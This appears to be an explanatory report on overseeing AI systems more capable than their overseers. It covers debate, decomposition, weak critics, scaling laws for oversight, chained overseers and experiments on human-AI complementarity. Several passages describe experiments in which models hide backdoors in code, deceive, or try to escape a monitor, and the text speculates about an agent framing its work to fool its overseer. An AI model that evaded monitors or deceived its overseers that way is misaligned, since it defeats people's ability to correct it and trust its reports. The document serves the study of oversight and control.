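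Relying on a single AI adviser with no opponent may be worse, though. In earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not the advisers were right. Stronger advisers therefore made the judges less accurate when the experimenters assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a very short debate on 192 people. Everyone answered difficult questions with two possible answers and could talk to an AI system before deciding. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They seemed to help on questions the AI system had originally got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who read the arguments were also worse at estimating how likely they were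 to be right. A debate may give people reasons to doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

Decomposition divides work that is too large to judge into pieces small enough to judge. The planner might ask an AI system to break the sixty-page proof into 200 claims, each following from a few others. She, or an assistant she trusts, checks the claims one at a time and splits any that are still too hard. Then she checks that the pieces together support the conclusion. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues suggested a version in which the assistants that help with the pieces become more capable as training continues. Overman and Bayati cite research on mathematical reasoning in which supervising each step worked better than supervising only the final answer.

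Small errors accumulate. If the planner judges each of the 200 claims correctly 99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she judges all of them correctly is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A second independent check of every claim would raise this to about 98%, if a claim is misjudged only when both checks fail. But two checks by the same AI model are unlikely to be independent. A single error can also have serious consequences, as when OpenAI's sign error led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts. Some work is also hard to check in pieces. A reader can approve every paragraph of a business plan without noticing that the plan as a whole is a bad idea.

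An AI critic looks for faults and reports them to the overseer. It can be much weaker than the system it criticises and still be useful, as long as a person can confirm the faults it finds. The planner could test a critic by planting errors in old timetables and counting how many it catches. She would also have to count its false alarms, because she would soon stop reading its reports if it raised forty false alarms for each real fault.

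Overman and Bayati combine several weak critics and, unusually for this field, prove something about the result. Their method works as follows:

1. The main AI agent proposes several actions and rates how valuable each would be. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Each critic rates every action as well. An action's "concern" is the total amount by which the critics' ratings of it differ from their ratings of the default.
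3. The method picks the action with the highest value minus λ times concern, where λ is a number that sets how cautious to be.
4. After the action, someone records whether it caused harm. Harm raises λ, and a safe outcome lowers it slightly.

The last step controls how often harm happens. Suppose the user will accept harm from 5% of actions. Each harmful action then raises λ by 0.95 units and each safe one lowers it by 0.05, so nineteen safe actions cancel out one harmful one. If more than one action in twenty is harmful, λ keeps rising until the method selects the default. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below the target, even if circumstances change in the worst possible way, provided that enough caution would eventually prevent the harm. In tests on a modified set of programming tasks, weaker critics restrained a stronger AI agent that the researchers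 had set up to misbehave.

This guarantee covers only harm that somebody observes. If an AI agent's work contains a flaw that nobody notices, the method records a safe outcome and becomes slightly less cautious. A long-run average also offers little protection if one of the harmful actions is irreversible. So the method suits work where an overseer can test outcomes quickly and reliably but cannot predict which actions will fail the test.

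### How the odds change with the capability gap

None of these methods comes with a general answer to how large a gap it can tolerate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and give each side a rating of the kind that chess players have. If the system's rating exceeds the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of success is

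1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

An overseer rated equal to the system has an even chance. Its chance falls to 24% if it is rated 200 points lower, 9.1% if 400 points lower and 1% if 800 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may depend only loosely on general capability. Engels and colleagues propose that the relationship has three phases. Below some level of general capability, a system cannot play the game at all. Above that level, skill rises linearly with capability until the system plays as well as possible, after which further capability makes no difference.

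They tested the idea on a simple game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. AI models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three phases. The player who goes first can always win, however capable her opponent is, by saying "1" and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. An overseer would like all of her work to resemble this game, and a Lean check comes close.

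Engels and colleagues then had AI models play both sides of four games that are more like real oversight. To measure general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. From straight lines fitted to the results, they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in general:

| Game | The overseer's job | What more general capability did | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
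|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers talk and vote to find the player who is secretly working against them | Helped both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument and picks the correct answer | Helped the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Helped the hider more than the inspector | 10.0% |
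| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Helped the monitor, with little effect on the escaping system | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. An overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games, so their lower success rates could reflect more skill.

The debate results are more encouraging about whether judges or debaters gain more from progress. On the main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, partly because debaters argue against each other and a general improvement in arguing cancels out. Results were similar on two other sets, but on a fourth, greater capability made little difference to either side.

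Backdoor Code shows the less favourable pattern, but the reason for it makes it less worrying. More capable models succeeded more often because the programs they altered were more likely to keep working, as the rules required. When a model produced a working program with a hidden fault, its capability made no difference to how often the inspector missed the fault.

### Chains of overseers

A large gap might be manageable if it were divided into smaller ones. In nested oversight, people use an AI system they trust to oversee one that is slightly more capable. If that works, they trust the second system to oversee a third, and so on. The planner would never have to judge the most capable system herself. But every step has to work, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

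Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first trusted overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill, both at overseeing and at evading oversight. Whether a chain helps then depends on how an overseer does against an opponent of equal general capability. In an even game, the two would have equal chances. The final system would then be 400 points ahead of the first overseer at the task itself, just as it is in general. In a game that favours overseers, the final system might need its whole 400-point advantage just to draw level, which makes the task gap zero. The equations in Engels and colleagues give these results:

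| Number of steps | Even game: chance at each step | Even game: whole chain | Overseer-friendly game: chance at each step | Overseer-friendly game: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 5.8% | 76% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 1.7% | 85% | 52% |

In the even game, each step is safer when it is smaller, but the overseer never has more than a 50% chance of winning a step, so adding steps makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. In the overseer-friendly game, an overseer would beat an equally capable system ten times out of eleven. Splitting the gap into two steps brings each contest closer to those odds, which more than makes up for having to win twice. With four steps, the extra chances of failure cancel most of the gain.

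So a chain can only extend an advantage that overseers already have over equally capable systems. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that start in the overseer's favour and improve faster for overseers than for the systems they oversee. This seems more useful than adding links to a chain that has neither property.

If developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI systems and a single failure means permanent loss of control, even a good chain has to succeed every time. With a 99% chance of success in each round, the chance of at least one failure within 69 rounds is about 50%.

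The percentages from the four games are poor forecasts for real AI systems. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model acting out an escape may behave very differently from one that tries to escape without being told to. The hidden faults were often obvious to humans. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far less capable than those of late 2026, and nobody knows whether the fitted lines stay straight for more capable models. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps, and the steps in a real chain may not be independent. If the second system has a subtle fault that the first one misses, it may overlook the same fault in the third. The arithmetic in the table above does not depend on the games, but it does assume independent steps.

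### The person at the start of the chain

AI models played both sides in all of these games, whereas the first overseer in a real chain is presumably a person. Bowman and colleagues gave early grounds for optimism about people in 2022, when participants who could question an AI model did better than either the model or unaided participants. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were more likely to answer wrongly, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. They also found that some of the benefit could have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve.

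Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. Before talking to it or seeing its answer, they gave that answer an average probability of about 53% of being correct. Afterwards they gave it 81%. Their estimates rose less when the answer was wrong, but even then the odds they gave it roughly doubled. Participants ended up slightly less accurate than the AI system alone.

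Some participants caught the system's mistakes. The researchers read 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the system's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the system simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both. In these 40 conversations, participants were meaningfully overseeing the system, usually with only patience and some well-chosen questions.

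In a second study, participants could check long AI-written answers by searching the internet, and half of them also had AI-written guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be right tend to notice whatever supports it, which is known as confirmation bias. This is a particular problem for a manager whose AI agent is nearly always right, because she reasonably expects its answers to be correct and so becomes worse at spotting the ones that aren't.

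An AI system can also influence its overseer by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The human persuaders chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and earned more if they did well. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the human persuaders did.

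The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, with about 90 seconds between them, its lead disappeared. Without the limits, it had written nearly 300 words at a time and answered almost immediately. It seems to have won mostly by presenting more information than a person could.

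These experiments measured how far people moved, but there was no answer key to show whether they moved towards the truth. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0, so a trained overseer might resist better than most participants did. Even so, the results are a problem for any method in which a person hears from only one AI system. Debate is partly protected because both sides can write 300 words at a time.

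An overseer who is unsure about a conclusion can sometimes look at how the system reached it, as METR's testers did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside mathematicians have much less to work with, because OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts with only ten summaries of its model's reasoning. Even accurate written reasoning helps an overseer only if she can follow it.

The planner could protect herself from persuasion by limiting her AI agent to human speed, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But at 50 words every 90 seconds, the agent would take twelve hours to explain a sixty-page proof with 400 words a page. She would probably do better to ask for a version of the proof that a computer can check, and spend the time comparing its definitions with her railway.

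## What a human check adds when the AI is usually right

Suppose the railway planner's AI agent also runs the line and decides, several times an hour, which of two late trains should wait. The agent doesn't prove that its decisions are right, so the planner watches on a screen and can overrule any of them. She is good at making these decisions, but the agent is better. Leaving aside benefits unrelated to accuracy, such as giving passengers someone to hold responsible, does the railway run better with her watching?

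### Opportunity and risk

Imagine that an examiner later works out the correct answer to 1,000 of these decisions and counts how often each of them would have got it right:

| | AI agent right | AI agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Planner wrong** | 80 | 20 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the AI agent is right in 950 and the planner in 900. In 30 cases, her answer would correct an error by the AI agent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of such cases the opportunity, which here is 3%. In 80 cases, her answer would replace a correct one with a mistake. They call that share the risk, which here is 8%.

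If she overrules the AI agent every time they disagree, she corrects 30 decisions and makes 80 correct ones wrong. Accuracy changes by the opportunity minus the risk, so it falls from 95% to 90%, which is her own accuracy.

A perfect chooser, who always knew which of the two to believe, would be wrong only in the 20 cases that both get wrong. That leaves 980 correct decisions, 30 more than the AI agent makes alone and 80 more than the planner does. The gain over the better of the two is always the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is the opportunity when the AI is better.

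The planner is not a perfect chooser, but she need not overrule every time she disagrees either. If she acts on a fraction *a* of the opportunity cases and a fraction *b* of the risk cases, accuracy changes by

*a* × opportunity − *b* × risk.

With the numbers in the table, she does more good than harm only if she is at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong.

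Now suppose the developer releases a better model, which is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. The opportunity can't exceed the number of cases the AI gets wrong, so it is now at most 10. If she is right in 6 of those 10, and still right in 900 cases overall, then she is wrong in 96 of the cases the AI gets right, so the risk is 96 cases. To break even, she now has to be 16 times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong.

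This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, and so do the experiments below. But the errors that remain may be more serious, and catching six errors a month matters as much as catching thirty if each of the six does five times the harm. The harm from overruling the AI needlessly also matters. If letting an error through is 200 times as bad as stopping a train for no reason, the planner's stops do more good than harm even when 199 of every 200 are needless. So the case for a human check is strongest where a person can pause the work with little harm and a missed error would be a disaster, and weakest where the AI makes few errors and neither a missed error nor a needless stop does much harm.

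### What earlier experiments found

Researchers use "complementarity" to mean that a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. It is less common than one might hope. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

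Because the experiments used different scores, the review expresses each difference in standard deviations. On average, people working with an AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone. A company that compares its staff with and without an AI tool would therefore usually conclude that the tool is worth having. If it also tested the AI alone and the AI did better, it might question whether it still needed the staff.

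The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One of the pooled experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
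| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The bird-watchers could tell which of the AI's answers looked wrong. The people reading hotel reviews did barely better than chance at their task, and were presumably no better at judging which of the AI's answers to reject.

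In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Many companies set up human oversight this way, but people and AI can also divide a task between them. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. The average result was positive, though three experiments are too few to establish much. Results were also better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between fixed options.

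In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. A newer review by the team behind the 2024 one largely answers this objection. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for papers on generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The agents found 420 suitable papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone.

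The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and an average across such different tasks is a poor guide to any particular job. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments, on two generations of AI, had similar results. In the newer set, too, people and AI together did better when they divided the work, although those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

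### Similar scores, different mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested whether people could still add something when overseeing AI. They put together 3,957 questions from eight datasets, and many of the questions resemble an overseer's work. In some, people had to judge whether an AI's plan of action was dangerous, and in others, whether an AI model was lying or secretly sabotaging a task. The researchers recruited 416 people online. Three of them answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

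The committees were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, the AI model in the main comparison, was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions only the committees were right, and on 15.5% only the model was. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%.

That opportunity is smaller because many questions that are hard for an AI are also hard for people. The committees were right on only 36.7% of the model's errors. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those errors, and the opportunity would have been about 21.7%.

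Even so, the committees were more useful partners than a second AI model. Sonnet's mistakes had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, while people's mistakes had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's. On the held-out test questions, someone who always picked the right answer when either member of a pair gave it would have scored 74.9% with the two models, and at least 78.1% with people and either model. This is one of the better arguments for keeping a person involved when a second AI opinion costs almost nothing.

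But a person or a rule has to choose between the model and the raters. The researchers tried rules that used the model's confidence, the raters' confidence or both, in 260 different configurations. For each configuration they took whichever rule did best on the test questions, which overstates the result because nobody could know the best rule in advance. Even then, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. The company would have done slightly better by finding out which source was more accurate on each kind of task and using only that source.

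The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to error, and such rules don't refer a question to a person when the model is confidently wrong. Given a random question it answered correctly and a random one it got wrong, Sonnet was more confident on the correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers deliberately looked for tasks that are difficult for AI, so the 12.7% is not a forecast for AI oversight in general. They rejected datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more, including one on finding hidden backdoors in programs, where the model scored 95.8%. People could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers on that dataset.

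Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something similar with a wider gap between the model and people. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on their test questions, while committees of online recruits scored 49.9%. The committees were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions (the opportunity), which implies that the model was right and the committees wrong on about 28% (the risk). The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, mostly by leaving people out. The rules they tested used the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

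That gain could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that, if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it only about 5% of the time. On the questions about deception, where an overseer would most want a warning, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

### Help that hides the AI's mistakes

An obvious response is to give the overseer help from an AI. If the planner catches only a third of the AI agent's errors, she might catch more after seeing its reasons. But she might also agree with it too readily, which researchers call over-reliance.

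Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification but no sign of which Sonnet preferred. The table compares committees with and without this help. Some of its figures are calculated from those the researchers report.

| | Without help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
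| Accuracy where the AI was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Perfect chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The committees lost almost half of their ability to correct the AI, and even a perfect chooser would have gained less from them. A company that tracked only their accuracy would have seen a small drop and not worried much about it.

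The second kind of help could mislead a company even more. Gemini split each task into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. When detailed plans were dangerous, raters recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with the divided tasks and 81.2% with the suggested answers.

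On questions about lying, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one. The order was random, so they were not simply taking Sonnet's favourite because it came first. Perhaps Sonnet's justifications for its wrong favourites were more convincing. Or perhaps the features of the question that misled Sonnet misled people too, and the list gave them less reason to think for themselves.

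These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study with different people and have no record of assigning them at random. They corrected two problems that had distorted the comparisons, but there may be others. On one dataset, the unaided committees at one point had about seven members and the aided ones about three, which made the unaided committees look better than they were. On another, software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made help look more useful than it was.

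The AI systems that helped the raters also could not use a search engine, while the models they were scored against could search on two of the datasets. Raters may therefore have received worse advice than the model's own score suggests. On one of those datasets, a set of factual questions, the suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points. On questions about bias, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Over-reliance plausibly explains the overall pattern, but bad suggestions on particular tasks may have caused part of the drop in raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong.

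The results of Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less strongly. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people agreeing with the model when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong.

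Dividing tasks into parts caused a different problem in that study. In one task, raters had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation that appeared to be about gardening. The model split the conversation into questions about gardening, and people could have answered all of them correctly without considering the AI's behavior.

### A fact-checking task where people helped

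Combining people and AI sometimes works. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI fact-checker and online recruits judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. The AI, which had a search engine, got 87.7% right. Recruits got 75.1% right individually and 80.6% when several of them voted.

The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when more than 62% of the runs agreed, and used the human vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

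The 62% threshold was among the few that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly inflated. But the gain held up, with 90.3% accuracy, when the researchers kept the threshold and collected new human ratings. Unlike in the study by Shi and colleagues, confidence could be used here to find a small group of cases on which the generally weaker party was the better judge. A railway planner could try the same thing by checking only the decisions on which repeated runs of her AI agent disagree.

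Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the 280 difficult sentences, each on a separate group of raters, and compared them with a group that had no help. Three of these groups show the trade-off:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from web pages | 79.3% | 64.0% |
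| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below the group with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's whole case agreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. A vote among people with this evidence raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, with nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI alone.

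Some of that last improvement may come from practice. The researchers drew on the same pool of people throughout, and the unaided votes in the comparison came from the first round. In a later round, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. By then, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full case with its confidence made people less accurate on the difficult sentences. Help that improves a new overseer's accuracy may therefore reduce it once they have experience, so a company would have to keep testing it.

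Fact-checking also suits people unusually well. Anyone who can read a web page can compare it with a sentence, and the correct answers came from careful human raters. The planner can't check most of her AI agent's decisions this way, because no quotation exists that would settle whether they are right.

### Chess after the machines became stronger

Chess shows what can happen to a human contribution over a longer period. Chess programs, called engines, overtook the best players long ago, and some people have tried to help them ever since. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, people and engines could play as a team. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), a study of such teams, they outperformed both the best humans and the best engines, even though the engines were already superhuman. The players said they had learned where they were better than their engine.

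The study also built artificial teams to find out how much a weaker partner could contribute. Each team paired a program that imitates human play with a much stronger engine called Leela, and had to follow one or the other on each move. Perfect choices would have made the team much stronger than Leela alone, so the weaker partner had something to add, as in Shi's committees. But recognizing when to follow the weaker partner was a separate skill. A chess expert could identify only a small part of the moves on which it was better, and a neural network trained to choose did better than the expert.

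Correspondence chess players disagree about whether people can still help a modern engine. They have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines freely. If the players contributed nothing useful, the result would presumably depend on who had the better computer.

Jon Edwards, who won the federation's 32nd world championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) of moves that he says engines could not have found. In one game, an opening book recommended castling, and so did the engines of the time, because it kept White a pawn ahead. But castling led to a drawn endgame, since Black could block the way forward. Edwards moved a rook instead and won the endgame that followed. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with a move that seemed to lose a piece if one didn't look far enough ahead.

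However, Edwards thinks neural-network engines have closed most of these gaps within a couple of years. The main hope he sees for people is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where a plan can take more moves to work than an engine looks ahead. He tried this in the world final and needed 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn by one square. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules do not allow, and the game ended in a draw. One of the wins that brought him the title came from a clerical error.

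Others doubt that people still contribute anything. A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* in 2025 called correspondence chess unnecessary because engines already play one another in tournaments without human help. The results give that view some support. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the final that began in December 2024, and all of those were draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

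Draws are ambiguous evidence, though. If chess is a draw when both sides play well, and every player has an engine that almost never makes a mistake, then even a very helpful human has almost no mistakes to exploit. As before, the error rate limits how often a human can help. Alex Relyea, in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, argues that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can play much better with the extra time. If so, correspondence chess would be the last form of the game in which people stopped being useful.

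Entries for the preliminary rounds rose by about 23% in 2026, but this is weaker evidence that humans add anything to engines, because people also run marathons even though cars are faster. A direct test would pit a strong player using an engine against the same engine alone, on equal hardware, from positions unbalanced enough to produce some wins. Neither side of the dispute cites such a match.

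Even Edwards thinks there is little left for a human to do, so the two sides disagree more about the past than the present. If he is right about his 2017 game, people were still contributing roughly a decade after engines had overtaken them, which is a long time for an employer to have a reason to keep someone. But Edwards is an expert who chose his examples from his own wins, and a casual player who overruled a modern engine would lose.

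### Experts, answer keys and wider gaps

Most of the people in the newer experiments were online recruits without special training, unlike Edwards. In Jain's first round they worked through about 25 sentences an hour, while the planner may spend a whole afternoon on one decision. She also knows her line and can telephone a driver. Xu and colleagues say their results could look very different with experts, especially on graduate-level science, where their recruits were guessing at questions a specialist could work out. Experts could therefore have more opportunity to improve on the AI's answers, and they may also know better when to trust themselves, as the bird-watchers did. But an expert who is used to being right may overrule the AI too often.

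The AI systems were also not far ahead of the people checking them, leading Shi's committees by about 3 points, Jain's by 7 and Xu's by 19. Shi and colleagues say their experiments do not show how people would do alongside a superhuman system. With an AI that almost never erred, the risk would be close to the human's own error rate, and overruling it on a hunch would be almost entirely harmful unless a missed error were far worse than a false alarm.

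None of the errors in the human experiments came from an AI trying to get past its checker. Some questions asked people to recognise deception, but only in finished transcripts. An AI agent trying to hide something from the planner could present its work in whatever way had fooled her before.

All these calculations require knowing the right answers, which nobody could supply for an AI agent that was better than every expert. If the planner overruled such an agent, she might not know whether she had fixed a mistake or made one until the trains were late, and perhaps not even then. She could test herself with planted errors, as she might test an AI critic. But they would have to be errors that people can recognise, which a much more capable agent is least likely to make.

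## Goals, authority and responsibility

Suppose the AI agent is better than the planner at every question of fact, and she cannot tell which of her disagreements with it are justified. If all errors do equal harm, the railway will make fewer errors if she never overrules the agent. She might still be useful by saying what the timetable should achieve, telling the agent things it can't otherwise find out, holding the right to decide, or answering for the consequences.

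### What a less accurate manager could contribute

Somebody has to decide how much the village's first morning train matters compared with a faster service for commuters. The planner can do this even if all her own forecasts are bad.

However, the AI agent might learn what she wants better than she can state it. If it has seen her choose between three hundred pairs of timetables, it may predict her next choice correctly, even when that choice contradicts her written policy. Asking her would then only cause a delay. Even if she has no settled preference until she sees the options, the agent might still predict how she will react to them.

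Managers also work mostly towards other people's goals. The planner's own taste in timetables hardly matters, because the railway pays her to know what its passengers, owners and regulator want. What they want is a question of fact, which the AI agent could investigate by asking ten thousand passengers.

This weakens the argument that managers will keep their jobs because they define goals. In a careful version of the argument, AI may eventually match people's social skills, but managers will still have the ability and the right to define the higher-level goals worth pursuing. The ability could lose its value as AI gets better at working out what people want. The right is more durable, because being able to predict what a railway's owners would say doesn't give anyone the right to run it.

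The planner may also have information that the AI agent lacks. Perhaps the mayor told her over lunch that the village school will close next year, so the children won't need the early train. Even an AI agent with far better judgment could go wrong without that fact, but once she passes it on, the agent can use it better than she can. She may keep some of this advantage, because some people will probably always tell a person they trust things they wouldn't tell a machine or write down. That makes her a useful source but not necessarily a manager, just as the drivers know things about the line that nobody has written down but aren't in charge of the timetable.

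A right to decide does not depend on knowing best. A patient may refuse an operation although her surgeon understands it far better, and a town that pays for a railway may choose slower trains against all expert advice. No capability gap can remove this right, but the right may come to mean little in practice. If the town council accepts all of the AI agent's recommendations because it sees no reason to reject them, the agent is in effect deciding. The owners or the voters also delegate the planner's authority to her, and where the law allows, they could delegate it to software instead.

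The remaining issue is liability. After a collision, the injured passengers want compensation, and the fear of having to pay it makes people careful. But that fear helps only if the people who feel it can do something about the danger. The planner can do little about an error in a proof she cannot follow, so making her liable for it seems unfair and would do little to prevent collisions.

People who oversee a system without having a meaningful choice seem to feel less responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This doesn't show that they were less responsible, but it fits a common view in philosophy that people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood the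 situation well enough.

Putting a person at the end of the process can protect whoever made the important decisions from blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, since they had chosen to put such a system into use.

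*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) says governments should hold the developers and owners of the most advanced AI systems liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. These include harms that foreseeably result from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. This rule puts pressure on the companies that can make the system safer, but it gives them little reason to employ the planner, because a company can pay damages without her signature.

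### Lee's case for keeping people in charge

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people can keep control of AI agents with methods they already use on each other. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he proposes that companies let AI agents do routine work while people make the strategic decisions.

Lee starts with limited access. While testing Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software on the user's own computer, he found that it kept asking for permission to run commands. He often didn't understand the commands or the reasons for them, and he soon gave blanket permission for many common ones. Restricting the agent to the folder it was working in was a better safeguard. Other coding agents run on separate virtual machines, where they can't affect anything else. Employers also restrict their staff's access with keys and passwords,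 but one employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them. A company can make a new copy of an AI agent for each task, give it only what that task requires, and delete the copy if the result is bad.

At some point the work has to leave this confinement. Lee's next premise is that organisations already handle important decisions in three stages: someone writes a proposal, others review it, and someone carries it out only after that review. Software companies run automatic tests on new code, have an experienced developer read it, and may release it to 1% of users before the rest. Architects, lawyers and medical researchers have their own versions. Lee expects AI agents to write many of the proposals and help people review them, but he thinks the people who sign them will keep demanding proposals they can understand.

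He then argues that review adds relatively little time when the work itself is slow. An AI agent might one day draw a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes, but building the factory would still take months or years. A week or even a month of review would hardly change the opening date.

Finally, Lee thinks the reviewers will have something to add however capable the AI agent is. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise she left an important goal out of her instructions. Contractors and local officials may know things from private conversations that the agent had no access to. He concludes that it will always make sense to ask interested people for feedback before acting on a plan.

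The premise about slow projects is the strongest, because concrete takes just as long to set whether a human or an AI designed the building. But the slow pace only gives reviewers more time, and if the planner could not understand the sixty-page proof in a year, an extra month will not help her much.

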